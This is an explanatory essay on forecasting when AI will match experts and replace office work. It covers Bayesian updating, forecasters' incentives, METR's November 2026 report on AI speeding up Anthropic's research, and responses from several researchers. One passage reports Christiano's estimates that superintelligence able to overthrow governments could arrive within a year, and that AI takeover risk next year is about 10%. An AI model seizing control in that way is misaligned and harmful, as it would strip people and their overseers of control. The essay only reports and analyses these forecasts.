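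Staff at AI companies also have a financial reason to make high forecasts, because they often own shares that are worth more if AI can do most people's work. But over 35% of the Anthropic users surveyed in the company's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) expected AI to be able to do most of their work within a year. Most users don't gain financially from AI's success as staff do, so owning shares can't be the only reason for high expectations. These users had chosen to use AI, though, so they aren't typical workers either.

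Researchers could test these explanations. If staff are better informed, their forecasts for their own jobs should turn out more accurate in 2030. If the gap comes from self-selection, new employees should already hold these views on their first day. If it comes from money, people with more shares should expect faster progress than colleagues who do the same work. Without such tests, it seems reasonable to treat the staff's forecasts as good evidence about software work at AI companies and much weaker evidence about other office jobs.

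### Reasons to say less than one believes

Forecasters have motives to hold back as well as to exaggerate, though listeners tend to look only for the latter. An economist who wrongly predicts mass unemployment may never recover their reputation, whereas one who wrongly predicts a normal decade will have made the same mistake as many others. John Maynard Keynes observed in 1936 that it is better for one's reputation "to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". People who saw Gary Marcus ridicule Eric Schmidt's forecast about mathematics may have kept similar forecasts to themselves.

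People may also withhold a forecast because they worry about its effect. A minister may not want to frighten voters, and a manager who expects to need half as many accountants in 2032 has good reason not to tell them. Ord advises people who worry about AI to be less willing to say things that would discredit them if AI takes a long time to arrive. That advice could lead someone to describe their uncertainty more carefully, or to leave out a real chance of early arrival. The evidence for these motives is mostly anecdotal, so nobody can say whether they are stronger or weaker than the motives to exaggerate.

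### How much a motive should count

A statement is evidence only to the extent that the speaker would have said something else if the facts were different. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 30% chance that a new AI system can do the firm's accounts. If it can, an independent tester and a salesperson would each say "yes, it can" 90% of the time. If it can't, the tester would still say so 20% of the time and the salesperson 60%. A "yes" from the tester should raise the manager's estimate to 66%, but a "yes" from the salesperson should raise it only to 39%. If the salesperson would say "yes" whatever the facts, the estimate should stay at 30%.

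The salesperson's motive doesn't make the claim false, and it would be a mistake to lower the 30% because a salesperson made the claim, unless salespeople say "yes" more often about systems that don't work. The motive matters much less if the salesperson hands over last year's accounts as the system prepared them and the manager's own auditors can check the books. The motive may still have affected which accounts the salesperson showed, so the manager should ask for the others.

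The strength of an argument about when AI will replace people depends on its evidence, not on who makes it. METR's time horizons are the same whether an AI company or one of its critics quotes them. Anthropic would profit from the forecast that results from extrapolating them, but that doesn't show the extrapolation is wrong. A valid objection is that most office work is messier than METR's tasks.

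A statement that goes against the speaker's interest deserves extra weight. Kokotajlo was well known for expecting AGI early, and in 2025 moved the predicted date back, which led to embarrassing headlines. That revision was therefore better evidence that progress had been slower than Kokotajlo expected than the same statement from a lifelong sceptic would have been.

### Making a public forecast easier to trust

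Giving an interval is the easiest way to make a forecast more trustworthy, and Gaertig and Simmons' results suggest that it needn't make the speaker less credible. An interval alone doesn't show how likely the dates inside it are, so it works best with a probability for at least one date.

Forecasters who use a model should also distinguish its results from their own judgment. In April 2025, two versions of the *AI 2027* team's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland's own median was 2030, because the model might have contained errors or left something out. In January 2026, Lifland's forecast was a year and a half later than the newer model's for automated coding but a year and a half earlier for AGI, so quoting the model's dates as Lifland's would have been wrong for both.

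The Anthropic survey carries the same risk. When the researchers put people's answers into the company's economic model, the median growth in US output in 2030 was 17.1% using the staff's answers and 5.4% using the public's. A headline saying that Anthropic's staff expect 17% growth would be wrong, because that figure also depends on the model. Labels help, but every extra number gives a hurried reader another chance to pick the wrong one, as the coverage of Kokotajlo and Lifland showed.

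Of these remedies, only saying what would change one's mind shows how firm a forecast is. Forecasters should say how much they would revise the forecast, as well as in which direction. "I'd reconsider if progress slowed" is too vague to commit the speaker to anything, but within thirteen months others can hold a speaker to "If time horizons don't grow at all in 2027, I'll cut my 58% to 40%."

When forecasters disclose an interest, listeners learn which way to adjust the forecast but not by how much. Disclosures also tend to cover only money, although someone who has spent ten years predicting that AI will or won't replace people has a lot to lose from being wrong.

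### What a bet proves

A public bet seems to discourage exaggerated forecasts, since a person who exaggerates will lose money. At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed on a list of ten tasks, including writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

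Risking $20,000 to win $2,000 pays off on average only if the chance of winning is above about 91% (20,000/22,000). Taken at face value, the bet means Brundage was more than 91% sure. Marcus's side of the bet is much weaker evidence of confidence, because it pays off on average even if AI has only a 10% chance of failing.

But people have other reasons to bet. Both men got publicity for their views, and neither can get richer, because the money goes to charity. Psychologists have found that people who feel knowledgeable about a subject will pay extra to bet on their own judgment rather than on a chance event they consider equally likely. People may also bet as insurance. An accountant who thinks there is a 25% chance of losing the job to AI might pay $1,000 for a promise of $3,000 if that happens, even though the bet would make money on average only if the chance were above 33%.

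Bets on distant dates are even weaker evidence. People who expect AI to make everyone rich by 2040, or to cause a catastrophe, have little reason to want an extra $1,000 that year, so their refusal to bet shows little about what they believe. The bet between Marcus and Brundage is useful mainly because it made them write down the tasks, the deadline and who would judge. A forecaster can do that without staking any money, and twenty scored forecasts about next year would reveal more about their calibration than one bet.

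### Rewriting a weak forecast

The forecaster in the running example might be tempted to tell a reporter:

> "AI will probably replace white-collar workers by 2034."

The statement doesn't separate what AI can do from how many people have jobs. It uses "probably", and it presents the median of a very wide distribution as a deadline. It also leaves out the much lower estimates from two well-informed people that brought the forecaster's own figure down to 31%.

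A better version is longer, but its first sentence can stand alone if the reporter has room for only one. The numbers are the illustrative ones used so far, and the sizes of the possible changes are also illustrative.

> "I think there's about a 30% chance that by the end of 2036 AI will do virtually all cognitive work at least as well as top human experts. My own model gives 58%, but I've gone lower because two people who know the subject as well as I do say 30% and 5%. The model's range of dates is very wide, with about a one-in-four chance by the end of 2029 and a one-in-five chance that we'll wait until after 2050. I'm not predicting how many people will have office jobs, because that also depends on employers and customers. If AI starts matching experts on month-long projects in law and accounting, I'll go above 50%. If time horizons stop growing for a year, I'll go down to about 20%.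 I don't own shares in any AI company, but I've been predicting fast progress for years and I'd look silly if it stopped."

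## Revising the forecast when evidence arrives

The forecaster publicly promised to go above 50% if AI starts matching experts on month-long projects in law and accounting. Bayes's rule shows how strong the evidence has to be to justify a move of that size. Its inputs are how much weight each account of AI's future had beforehand and how likely the evidence was under each account.

### One trial, two accounts

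The illustrative mixture gives equal weight to a fast account, in which the time-horizon trend is a good guide to cognitive work in general, and a slow one, in which it isn't. Suppose that in January 2027 an independent trial finds that AI does two-week projects in law and accounting as well as experienced professionals. The forecaster had thought this 80% likely if the fast account is right and 30% likely if the slow one is. These figures are illustrative too. The new weight on the fast account is

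(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 = 73%.

If AI fails the trial, the forecaster uses 20% and 70% instead, and the weight on the fast account falls to 22%. The table shows how each result changes the forecast for Question A, with every wait measured from December 2026.

| | Weight on fast account | Median wait | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
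| Before the trial | 50% | 7.4 years | 26% | 58% |
| AI passes | 73% | 4.4 years | 37% | 73% |
| AI fails | 22% | 14.3 years | 13% | 39% |

One fairly ordinary result moves the median three years earlier or seven years later. The median lies in the gap between the mixture's two accounts, so a small change in their weights moves it a long way, even when the forecaster isn't overreacting. The chance of arrival within ten years changes by 15 to 19 percentage points, which is a better guide to how much the forecaster has learned.

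Only the ratio of the two likelihoods matters. A result that was 8% likely under the fast account and 3% likely under the slow one would have the same effect as this trial, even though it would surprise everybody. If a result was 3% likely under both, it would be just as surprising but shouldn't change the weights at all. It helps to write the likelihoods down before the result comes out, because afterwards people tend to feel that it was likely under their favourite account.

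A second, unrelated trial with the same result would raise the weight on the fast account to 88% and lower the median to 3.5 years. Ten newspaper articles about the first trial shouldn't change either number, because they all report the same evidence.

The forecaster's all-things-considered figure is 31%. If we treat that figure as a mix of the same two accounts, with only a tenth of the weight on the fast one, passing the trial raises it to 39%. Raising it above 50% would take evidence nearly six times as likely under the fast account as under the slow one, and passing the trial is only 2.7 times as likely. So the promise about month-long projects is reasonable only if success at them is very unlikely under the slow account.

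### Why a date can drift when a probability can't

Before the trial, the forecaster thinks AI has a 55% chance of passing. The average of the two possible new ten-year forecasts, weighted by their chances, is 0.55 × 73% + 0.45 × 39%, or 58%, the same as the current forecast. The two must match because anyone who expects next month's news to raise their probability, on average, already has a reason to raise it today.

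The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as AI meeting the standard in Question A by the end of 2036, but not to a median. The average of the two possible new medians is 8.9 years, a year and a half later than the present one, so the forecaster should expect the median to move later even though the expected change in the probability is zero.

Medians also move as time passes. If two years go by without AI matching the experts, and there is no other news, the mixture's median moves from spring 2034 to spring 2037, and the chance of arrival by the end of 2036 falls from 58% to 49%. The forecaster could foresee this fall, because the original 58% averages a 17% chance that AI would arrive in those two years, taking the probability to 100%, with an 83% chance that it wouldn't, taking the probability to 49%. A tritium atom is the extreme case, since its median decay date is always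 12.3 years away, however long it has already lasted. A forecaster who said "ten years away" in both 2020 and 2025 may have been wrong, but the repetition alone doesn't prove it.

### A test for moving too much

An outsider can sometimes tell that a forecaster overreacts to evidence without knowing what the evidence was. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) compare a probability's movement, which is the sum of its squared changes, with the fall in its uncertainty. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For someone who follows Bayes's rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

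The proof takes one line. If a forecast goes from p to p′, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

The forecaster expects p′ to equal p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. In the trial example, both quantities are about 0.028.

A forecaster might say 50% one year, 30% the next, then 50% again, and so on. Each swing adds 0.2², or 0.04, to the movement. After ten swings the forecaster is back at 50%, no surer than at the start, but the total movement is 0.40. That is already more than the 0.25 (the starting uncertainty) that a forecaster who starts at 50% should expect by the time the answer is known.

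That is suspicious, but one path proves little, because a sensible person can meet a run of conflicting evidence. In a 2019 draft of the article, Augenblick and Rabin prove that when the starting forecast is 50%, total movement exceeds 2.69 at most 5% of the time for someone who updates correctly. Based on numerical work, they believe the true cut-off is closer to 1.31. Even then, a forecast would need 33 swings between 50% and 30% to exceed it. Stubbornness is even harder to prove from one path. If a politician will win an election unless there is a gaffe, and every day passes without one, a correct forecast rises in such small steps that it hardly seems to move.

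The test works much better on many questions together. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand forecasters in the IARPA tournaments and found 20% more movement than there should have been. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others, so overreacting seems to be a habit. A forecaster with a few dozen settled questions can run the same test on their own forecasts.

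Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, gave 500 people clues of 16 different strengths about which of two equally likely things was true. Participants overreacted to weak clues and underreacted to strong ones. By the formula fitted to their answers, someone who should go from 50% to 51% goes to about 52%, and someone who should go from 50% to 90% goes only to about 83%. Overreaction changes to underreaction at clues that should take a person from 50% to about 64%.

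The same pattern appeared in sports betting and in options on the US stock market, where real money was at stake. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was close. Nobody has run this study on AI forecasts, but they seem especially prone to overreaction. The outcome is years away, and every week brings a new model or benchmark score, most of which are weak evidence about when AI will match top experts at everything.

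### Fifty years to five

Ord noted that the average Metaculus forecast for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years. The movement test doesn't apply directly to this change because dates, unlike probabilities, have no fixed scale. Augenblick and Rabin show that expected values can therefore move by any amount even when forecasters update rationally.

Turning the dates into a probability requires assuming a shape for the forecast. If it was lognormal with a log-spread of 1.0 throughout, like the slow account's, the chance of AGI within fifteen years of the starting date rose from 11% to 76%. A forecaster who updates correctly should see a forecast rise that much at most about 15% of the time (11/76), since otherwise the average of their later forecasts would be above 11%. So Metaculus users either met quite surprising evidence or started too low, and probably some of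 both. The site's users may also have changed over those years.

Repeatedly revising a forecast in one direction is a different fault from swinging back and forth. If a forecast moves earlier year after year, people can start to predict the next revision, and they should then make it at once. This is easy to say in hindsight, though, because making the whole revision in the first year would have required evidence that nobody had yet.

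The AI Futures Project's forecasters have changed direction twice. During 2025 they moved their dates later, and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported that their new outlook put superintelligence closer to 2034. In the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, the risk specialist Malcolm Murray said many others had also moved their dates later over the past year as they realised how uneven AI's performance was.

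In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues give several reasons, mainly about time horizons. METR had revised its measurements, and new models had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and lowered the required horizon from three years to one.

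A rough calculation shows that these two changes are enough to explain the revision. If, for example, eight doublings remained, they would take 44 months at the old pace and 32 at the new one. Cutting the required horizon to a third removes 1.6 doublings, or another six months. The total is about a year and a half, which is how far Kokotajlo's median moved. The arithmetic is sound, but it means that most of the revision rested on one chart and one forecaster's impression of a single model.

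Two changes of direction in about a year aren't enough to show whether the project revises its forecast too readily. The project had said it would move both ways, and a forecaster whose revisions all go one way is more worrying. The forecast dates moved a lot, but a median of a few years is very sensitive to the assumed doubling time.

### What happened in November 2026

The third revision was the biggest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, after METR staff spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at the company. They examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

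According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the preceding nineteen months, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI's own contribution accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

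In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) sets out the weaknesses. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Most of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders must take much of the conclusion on trust. METR did rule out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

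Five days later the AI Futures Project published a new forecast. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's findings that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. In their own model, with settings less than three months old, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that AI would surpass the best human AI researchers before 2029. Now every member of the team expected this to happen in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed progress by much. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

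When a forecaster reads a report of something their model gave a 4% chance, they can doubt the model or doubt the report. Suppose, for illustration, that METR would report a speed-up this large 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Someone who fully trusted the model and started from 4% should end at 25%, still thinking the report is probably wrong. Someone who already suspected that the model was too cautious, and started from 20%, should end at 67%. Two careful people could therefore read the same report and disagree about whether to believe it.

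Lifland and colleagues mostly doubted the model. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, the model's median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a match to a much smaller speed-up in May. Simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one is a simplified version of the same model and several use Anthropic's data or its staff's reports of their own productivity. The team looked for what went wrong with the model but says it reached no strong conclusions.

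Some of November's news had also been public since August, when Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's private central estimate was just below two. Anyone who had believed the August statement should have changed their forecast less in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks that many people were correcting an earlier failure to update, while others were overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

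### Patel and Christiano

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, would have said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

METR's report was only part of the reason Patel changed position. Patel had been moving that way for three months, mainly because of mathematics, where models went from struggling with school contests in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Patel argues that AI research resembles the mathematics AI is good at, because researchers can try huge numbers of ideas and measure which ones improve a model without needing a new theory. Patel also cites Anthropic's figure that its Claude models led over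 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave three lectures that month on how close the danger was. The introduction to Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) reports Christiano's estimate of a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, companies will build superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the risk over the next 6 to 12 months had gone from hypothetical to "pretty severe".

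Christiano gives this a one in three chance of happening within a year, so he still thinks it more likely than not that it won't. Headlines mostly reported a different number of his, as in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. That number is a forecast of AI seizing control, which is a different event from AI doing people's jobs, so it can't be converted into a date for Question A.

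Neither change of view is independent evidence, because Patel and Christiano were both responding to information that was also available to other forecasters. Someone who has already accounted for METR's report and the mathematical results should adjust their forecast only a little on learning that two well-informed people found them convincing. Patel's comparison between mathematics and AI research is more useful than the fact that Patel changed sides, because readers can check whether the comparison holds.

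### The case that people moved too fast

The economist Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but later had second thoughts. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) gives five objections, two of which are fundamental objections to the 1.7 figure.

One is about computing power, which companies use for experiments as well as for training. METR ruled out training compute, but if AI makes researchers faster, companies have reason to give them more compute for experiments, and Anthropic probably has. Tadepalli reports that in a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the usual growth rate of experimental compute would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.

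The other concerns how much AI helps each researcher. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling of the overall pace of progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' labour. Progress comes from training compute and better algorithms, so if training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments, and if the two matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Since the easy ideas run out sooner, Cotra guesses that the speed-up today is around tenfold. Anthropic staff's informal reports of a twelvefold speed-up fit this well.

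Tadepalli thinks such numbers are absurd, because even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply a speed-up of about 1.3 times per researcher and 1.10 to 1.12 times for overall progress.

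The OpenAI answers are better evidence than those from Anthropic's staff, who responded with emoji on Slack. But they compare the newest AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI, so they leave out whatever GPT-5.2 was already contributing. They also come from a different company. If the effects multiply, 1.24 from experiments and 1.11 from AI's help give about 1.4. That happens to match METR's figure when other companies' models are included, but it is well below the main estimate of 1.9. Tadepalli expects AI's true contribution to be higher than the survey implies. So the objections make 1.7 look too high, but they don't show that the acceleration isn't real.

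Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, which he and many others had dismissed because its internal models seemed weaker. Its public models have since caught up. If AI's help with research were already decisive, the companies with the best internal AI should have pulled further ahead. This argument is fair, though Tadepalli concedes that DeepMind's internal models may still be behind. The last objection is that people's updates have been suspiciously one-sided. Evidence over a few months usually points both ways, and a forecaster who notices only the alarming evidence will predict too early a date.

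Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI will improve itself explosively in the next three years without needing much more computing power or data. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Both agreed that the difference isn't huge and that either probability is high enough to require a plan.

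The table collects the November forecasts, because they concern different events and people often quote them as if they didn't.

| | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI surpasses the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About 33% within a year, without a slowdown |
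| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion makes AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Someone who gives the faster view a 20% chance needs evidence four times as likely under that view as under the slower one to reach 50%. Two unrelated results as strong as the trial in law and accounting would be more than enough, so Erdil and Kokotajlo could be much closer within a year. If 2027 passed without a superhuman AI researcher, that would be evidence against the faster view, but weaker than people may assume. If the chance of one appearing that year was 60% under the faster view and 10% under the slower one, and both views started with equal weight, its failure to appear would lower the probability of the faster view from 50% to 31%.

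### Evidence about AI research and evidence about other work

METR studied how fast one company improves its models on well-specified tasks. People who predict late dates have always doubted the step from such tasks to all cognitive work, and Tadepalli's first objection is that the report does not address it. Someone who thinks AI will struggle to learn law or management for lack of data, however good it gets at AI research, has little reason to change their mind because of METR's findings.

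Numbers make the point clearer. Suppose the November evidence persuades two people to raise the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 from 30% to 60%. The first thinks that such a system would give a 70% chance of meeting Question A by the end of 2030, and that without one the chance is 10%. Their forecast for Question A goes from 28% to 46%. The second agrees about the 10% but thinks the system would raise it only to 25%, so their forecast goes from 14.5% to 19%. They accept the same report and make the same revision about AI research, yet one moves four times as far as the other. (All of these figures are illustrative.)

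In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) accepts that the gap exists, saying that current AI is worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't take over as the podcast's video editor. The argument that the gap will close is that improvements in learning methods tend to be general. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, began as a way to translate text. GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, and Patel expects automated research to fit that much progress into a single year. This is a reasonable argument by analogy, but the only direct evidence would be AI doing well at work that nobody can score automatically.

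METR's report contains almost no evidence about Question B, on hours of paid work. A forecaster who moved their date for AI research by two years in November, and then moved their date for office employment by the same amount, has treated three separate questions as one.

The mixture in the running example dates from December 2026, after all of this had happened, so the forecaster shouldn't revise it again for METR's report.

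### Signs of moving too much or too little

Overreaction is easiest to spot in how someone treats ordinary news:

- They revise by about the same amount for a benchmark score as for a long study.
- They can't name a result that would have moved the forecast the other way. If AI passing a test would have brought the date closer, AI failing it should have pushed the date back.
- They move when the news breaks and again when commentators react to it.
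- Their forecast keeps returning to where it started, on one question after another.
- They revise every date together, from AI research to office jobs.

Refusing to move can pass for caution, especially among people who are proud of having ignored earlier hype. When Todd made his case for AGI by 2030, many readers accused him of falling for company propaganda, but his numbers for 2026 turned out too low. Some signs of it:

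- After each surprise, the person explains why that task was never a real test, though they hadn't said so beforehand.
- Their revisions are small and always in the same direction, so that anyone could guess the next one.
- Several things they called very unlikely have happened, and they still treat each as a fluke.
- They dismiss a report because its estimate is uncertain. METR's figure could be 1.3 or 3, and a forecaster who had assumed no acceleration at all should move in either case.

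## Acting on a forecast that remains uncertain

The illustrative mixture gives a 26% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive work (Question A) within three years. A worker or a government still has to decide whether to act on it, and some people think governments should ignore such numbers.

### Should governments use these probabilities?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a government that limits what people may do, for example by restricting the release of open AI models, owes them reasons they can examine. They know of only three ways to support a probability, and think none of them works for human extinction by AI. Insurers count past accidents among similar drivers, but no past events resemble extinction by AI closely enough to count. Astronomers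 can work out the chance of a huge asteroid impact from thousands of small ones because they know how the size of impacts relates to their frequency, but nobody has such a theory for AI. The third way is personal judgment, which varies widely between forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero.

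A forecaster's good track record wouldn't help much in judging their estimates of very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. That forecaster could overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Showing which forecaster was better would still take about a hundred million forecasts under a logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score.

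The argument is weaker against forecasts that AI will replace workers, as Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept. They think people can usefully forecast AI's test results and economic effects, and that a forecast needs less justification when it supports a modest policy, such as preparing for economic disruption. The problem with tiny probabilities also goes away, because a few dozen questions are enough to show that someone is overestimating if they say 60% about things that happen 30% of the time.

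Other parts of the argument apply here too. Question A, like extinction, has no good comparison class. For Question B, about hours of paid work, forecasters can at least look at what happened to jobs when earlier machines arrived. Nobody has a tested theory of either. How much this matters depends on the policy. Higher unemployment benefits cost money but don't restrict anyone. A law against replacing staff with AI would restrict companies, and they could fairly ask for better evidence than one forecaster's mixture.

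Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely. One reader replied that if the risk of extinction is so hard to estimate, they can't be confident of that either. The reader accepted their advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought the policies should also help if it is high.

### What slow evidence costs

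Ajeya Cotra is much more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor are, but has some sympathy for their view. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) compares science to a court of law, which throws out rumours even when they are good evidence. Scientific norms such as peer review also exclude some good evidence, so that people who began with very different opinions, or who have interests to protect, can agree on what is left. Cotra expects that if governments relaxed these standards, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write careful rules for AI.

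Waiting for experts to agree can delay action for decades. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, about eighty years before scientists reached anything like a consensus. AI changes much faster than the climate. In 2025 METR published a randomised trial in which AI tools from early that year seemed to make experienced programmers a little slower. When METR tried to study tools from late 2025, the experiment broke down because programmers so disliked the risk of having to work without AI that they dropped out or changed what they worked on.

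Cotra still hopes scientists can agree on enough to justify technical standards in time, partly because fast progress also produces new evidence quickly. Cotra is writing about catastrophes, but employment figures also lag the labour market by some months.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes a compromise in which policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the event. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, 1/3 is a reasonable probability of rolling a star. But the die could have as few as one star or as many as four.

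Two experts can give the same forecast of 26% while knowing very different amounts. One might be 26% sure that AI will arrive within three years and 74% sure that it won't. Another might be 5% sure that it will, 14% sure that it won't, and have no idea about the rest. Lohn's formula gives a probability of 26% for both, since 5/(5 + 14) is 0.26. Lohn concedes that the experts' answers are still guesses, and the results depend heavily on how analysts combine them. If two independent experts are 15% and 20% sure of a catastrophe and ignorant about everything else, their combined answers justify a forecast of 32%. If they are instead 85% and 80% sure that no catastrophe will happen, rather than ignorant about the rest, their answers justify only 3% or 4%.

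### When nobody knows the odds

The economist Frank Knight gave this kind of ignorance its usual name, "uncertainty." In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" for cases where people know how often each outcome occurs in a group of similar cases, and "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to such a group. One of his examples of risk is a champagne maker who can't tell which bottles will burst but knows what share of them will, and adds the loss to the price.

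The date for Question A is uncertain in Knight's sense. Knight thought that for a single decision the distinction between such uncertainty and measurable risk made "no difference for conduct", although people often conclude from it that probabilities are useless in such cases. Someone who knows only that an urn contains red and black balls, for example, has to bet as if the two colours were equally likely.

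Many people seem to avoid betting on unknown odds, even when no single estimate of those odds would justify both of their choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which makes sense if they think there are fewer than 30 blue marbles. But they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which makes sense only if they think there are more than 30 blue marbles.

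Some philosophers and economists use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares six rules for acting on such ranges. Under a worst-case rule, people judge each option by its average result at the least favourable probability in the range. Under a unanimity rule, they prefer one option to another only if it has the better average result at every probability in the range.

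Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, adds that people should rely only on beliefs they hold firmly enough for what is at stake. Someone betting a few dollars on a draw from an unfamiliar urn can put the chance of winning at 50%. For an enormous bet, a range such as 25% to 75% is safer. A doctor might think each of two patients has a two-thirds chance of a disease, but be more cautious about recommending invasive treatment to the one whose test results conflict.

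### When a rough probability is enough

Often the choice of rule makes no difference to the decision. Suppose a preparation costs 1, in any unit of money, and prevents a loss of 10 if AI meets the standard in Question A within three years. If the chance of that is p, the preparation saves 10p on average, so it is worthwhile when p is above 10%. Two people who put the chance at 15% and 40% disagree a lot about AI, but both should prepare. If the preparation costs 5, the threshold is 50%, and the mixture's 26% is too low to justify it.

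| Cost of preparing | Threshold | Using 26% | Worst-case rule, range 15–40% | Unanimity rule, range 15–40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Prepare | Prepare | Prepare |
| 3 | 30% | Don't | Prepare | No answer |
| 5 | 50% | Don't | Don't | Don't |

A better forecast could change the decision only for the preparation costing 3, because only its threshold lies inside the range. Thresholds also depend on how much of the loss a preparation prevents and what other benefits it brings. If the one costing 1 prevents only half the loss, its threshold doubles to 20%. If it instead prevents the whole loss and also brings a benefit worth 0.6 whatever happens with AI, its net cost is 0.4 and its threshold is 4%.

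A government that turns down the preparation costing 1 is acting as if the chance were below 10%, even if it refuses to use probabilities.

However, the 26% comes from the forecaster's own reasoning, and they should base a decision on their all-things-considered view. The two people whose lower forecasts brought the ten-year figure down to 31% never gave a three-year figure. If the forecaster reaches the same 31% by putting only a tenth of the weight on the fast account, the three-year chance is about 8%, just below the threshold for the cheapest preparation. It would be worth asking the other two for their three-year forecasts before deciding. If that isn't possible, preparing is the smaller mistake, because it loses 0.2 on average if the chance is really 8%, while not preparing loses 1.6 on average if it is really 26%.

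### Waiting for news, and steps that people can undo

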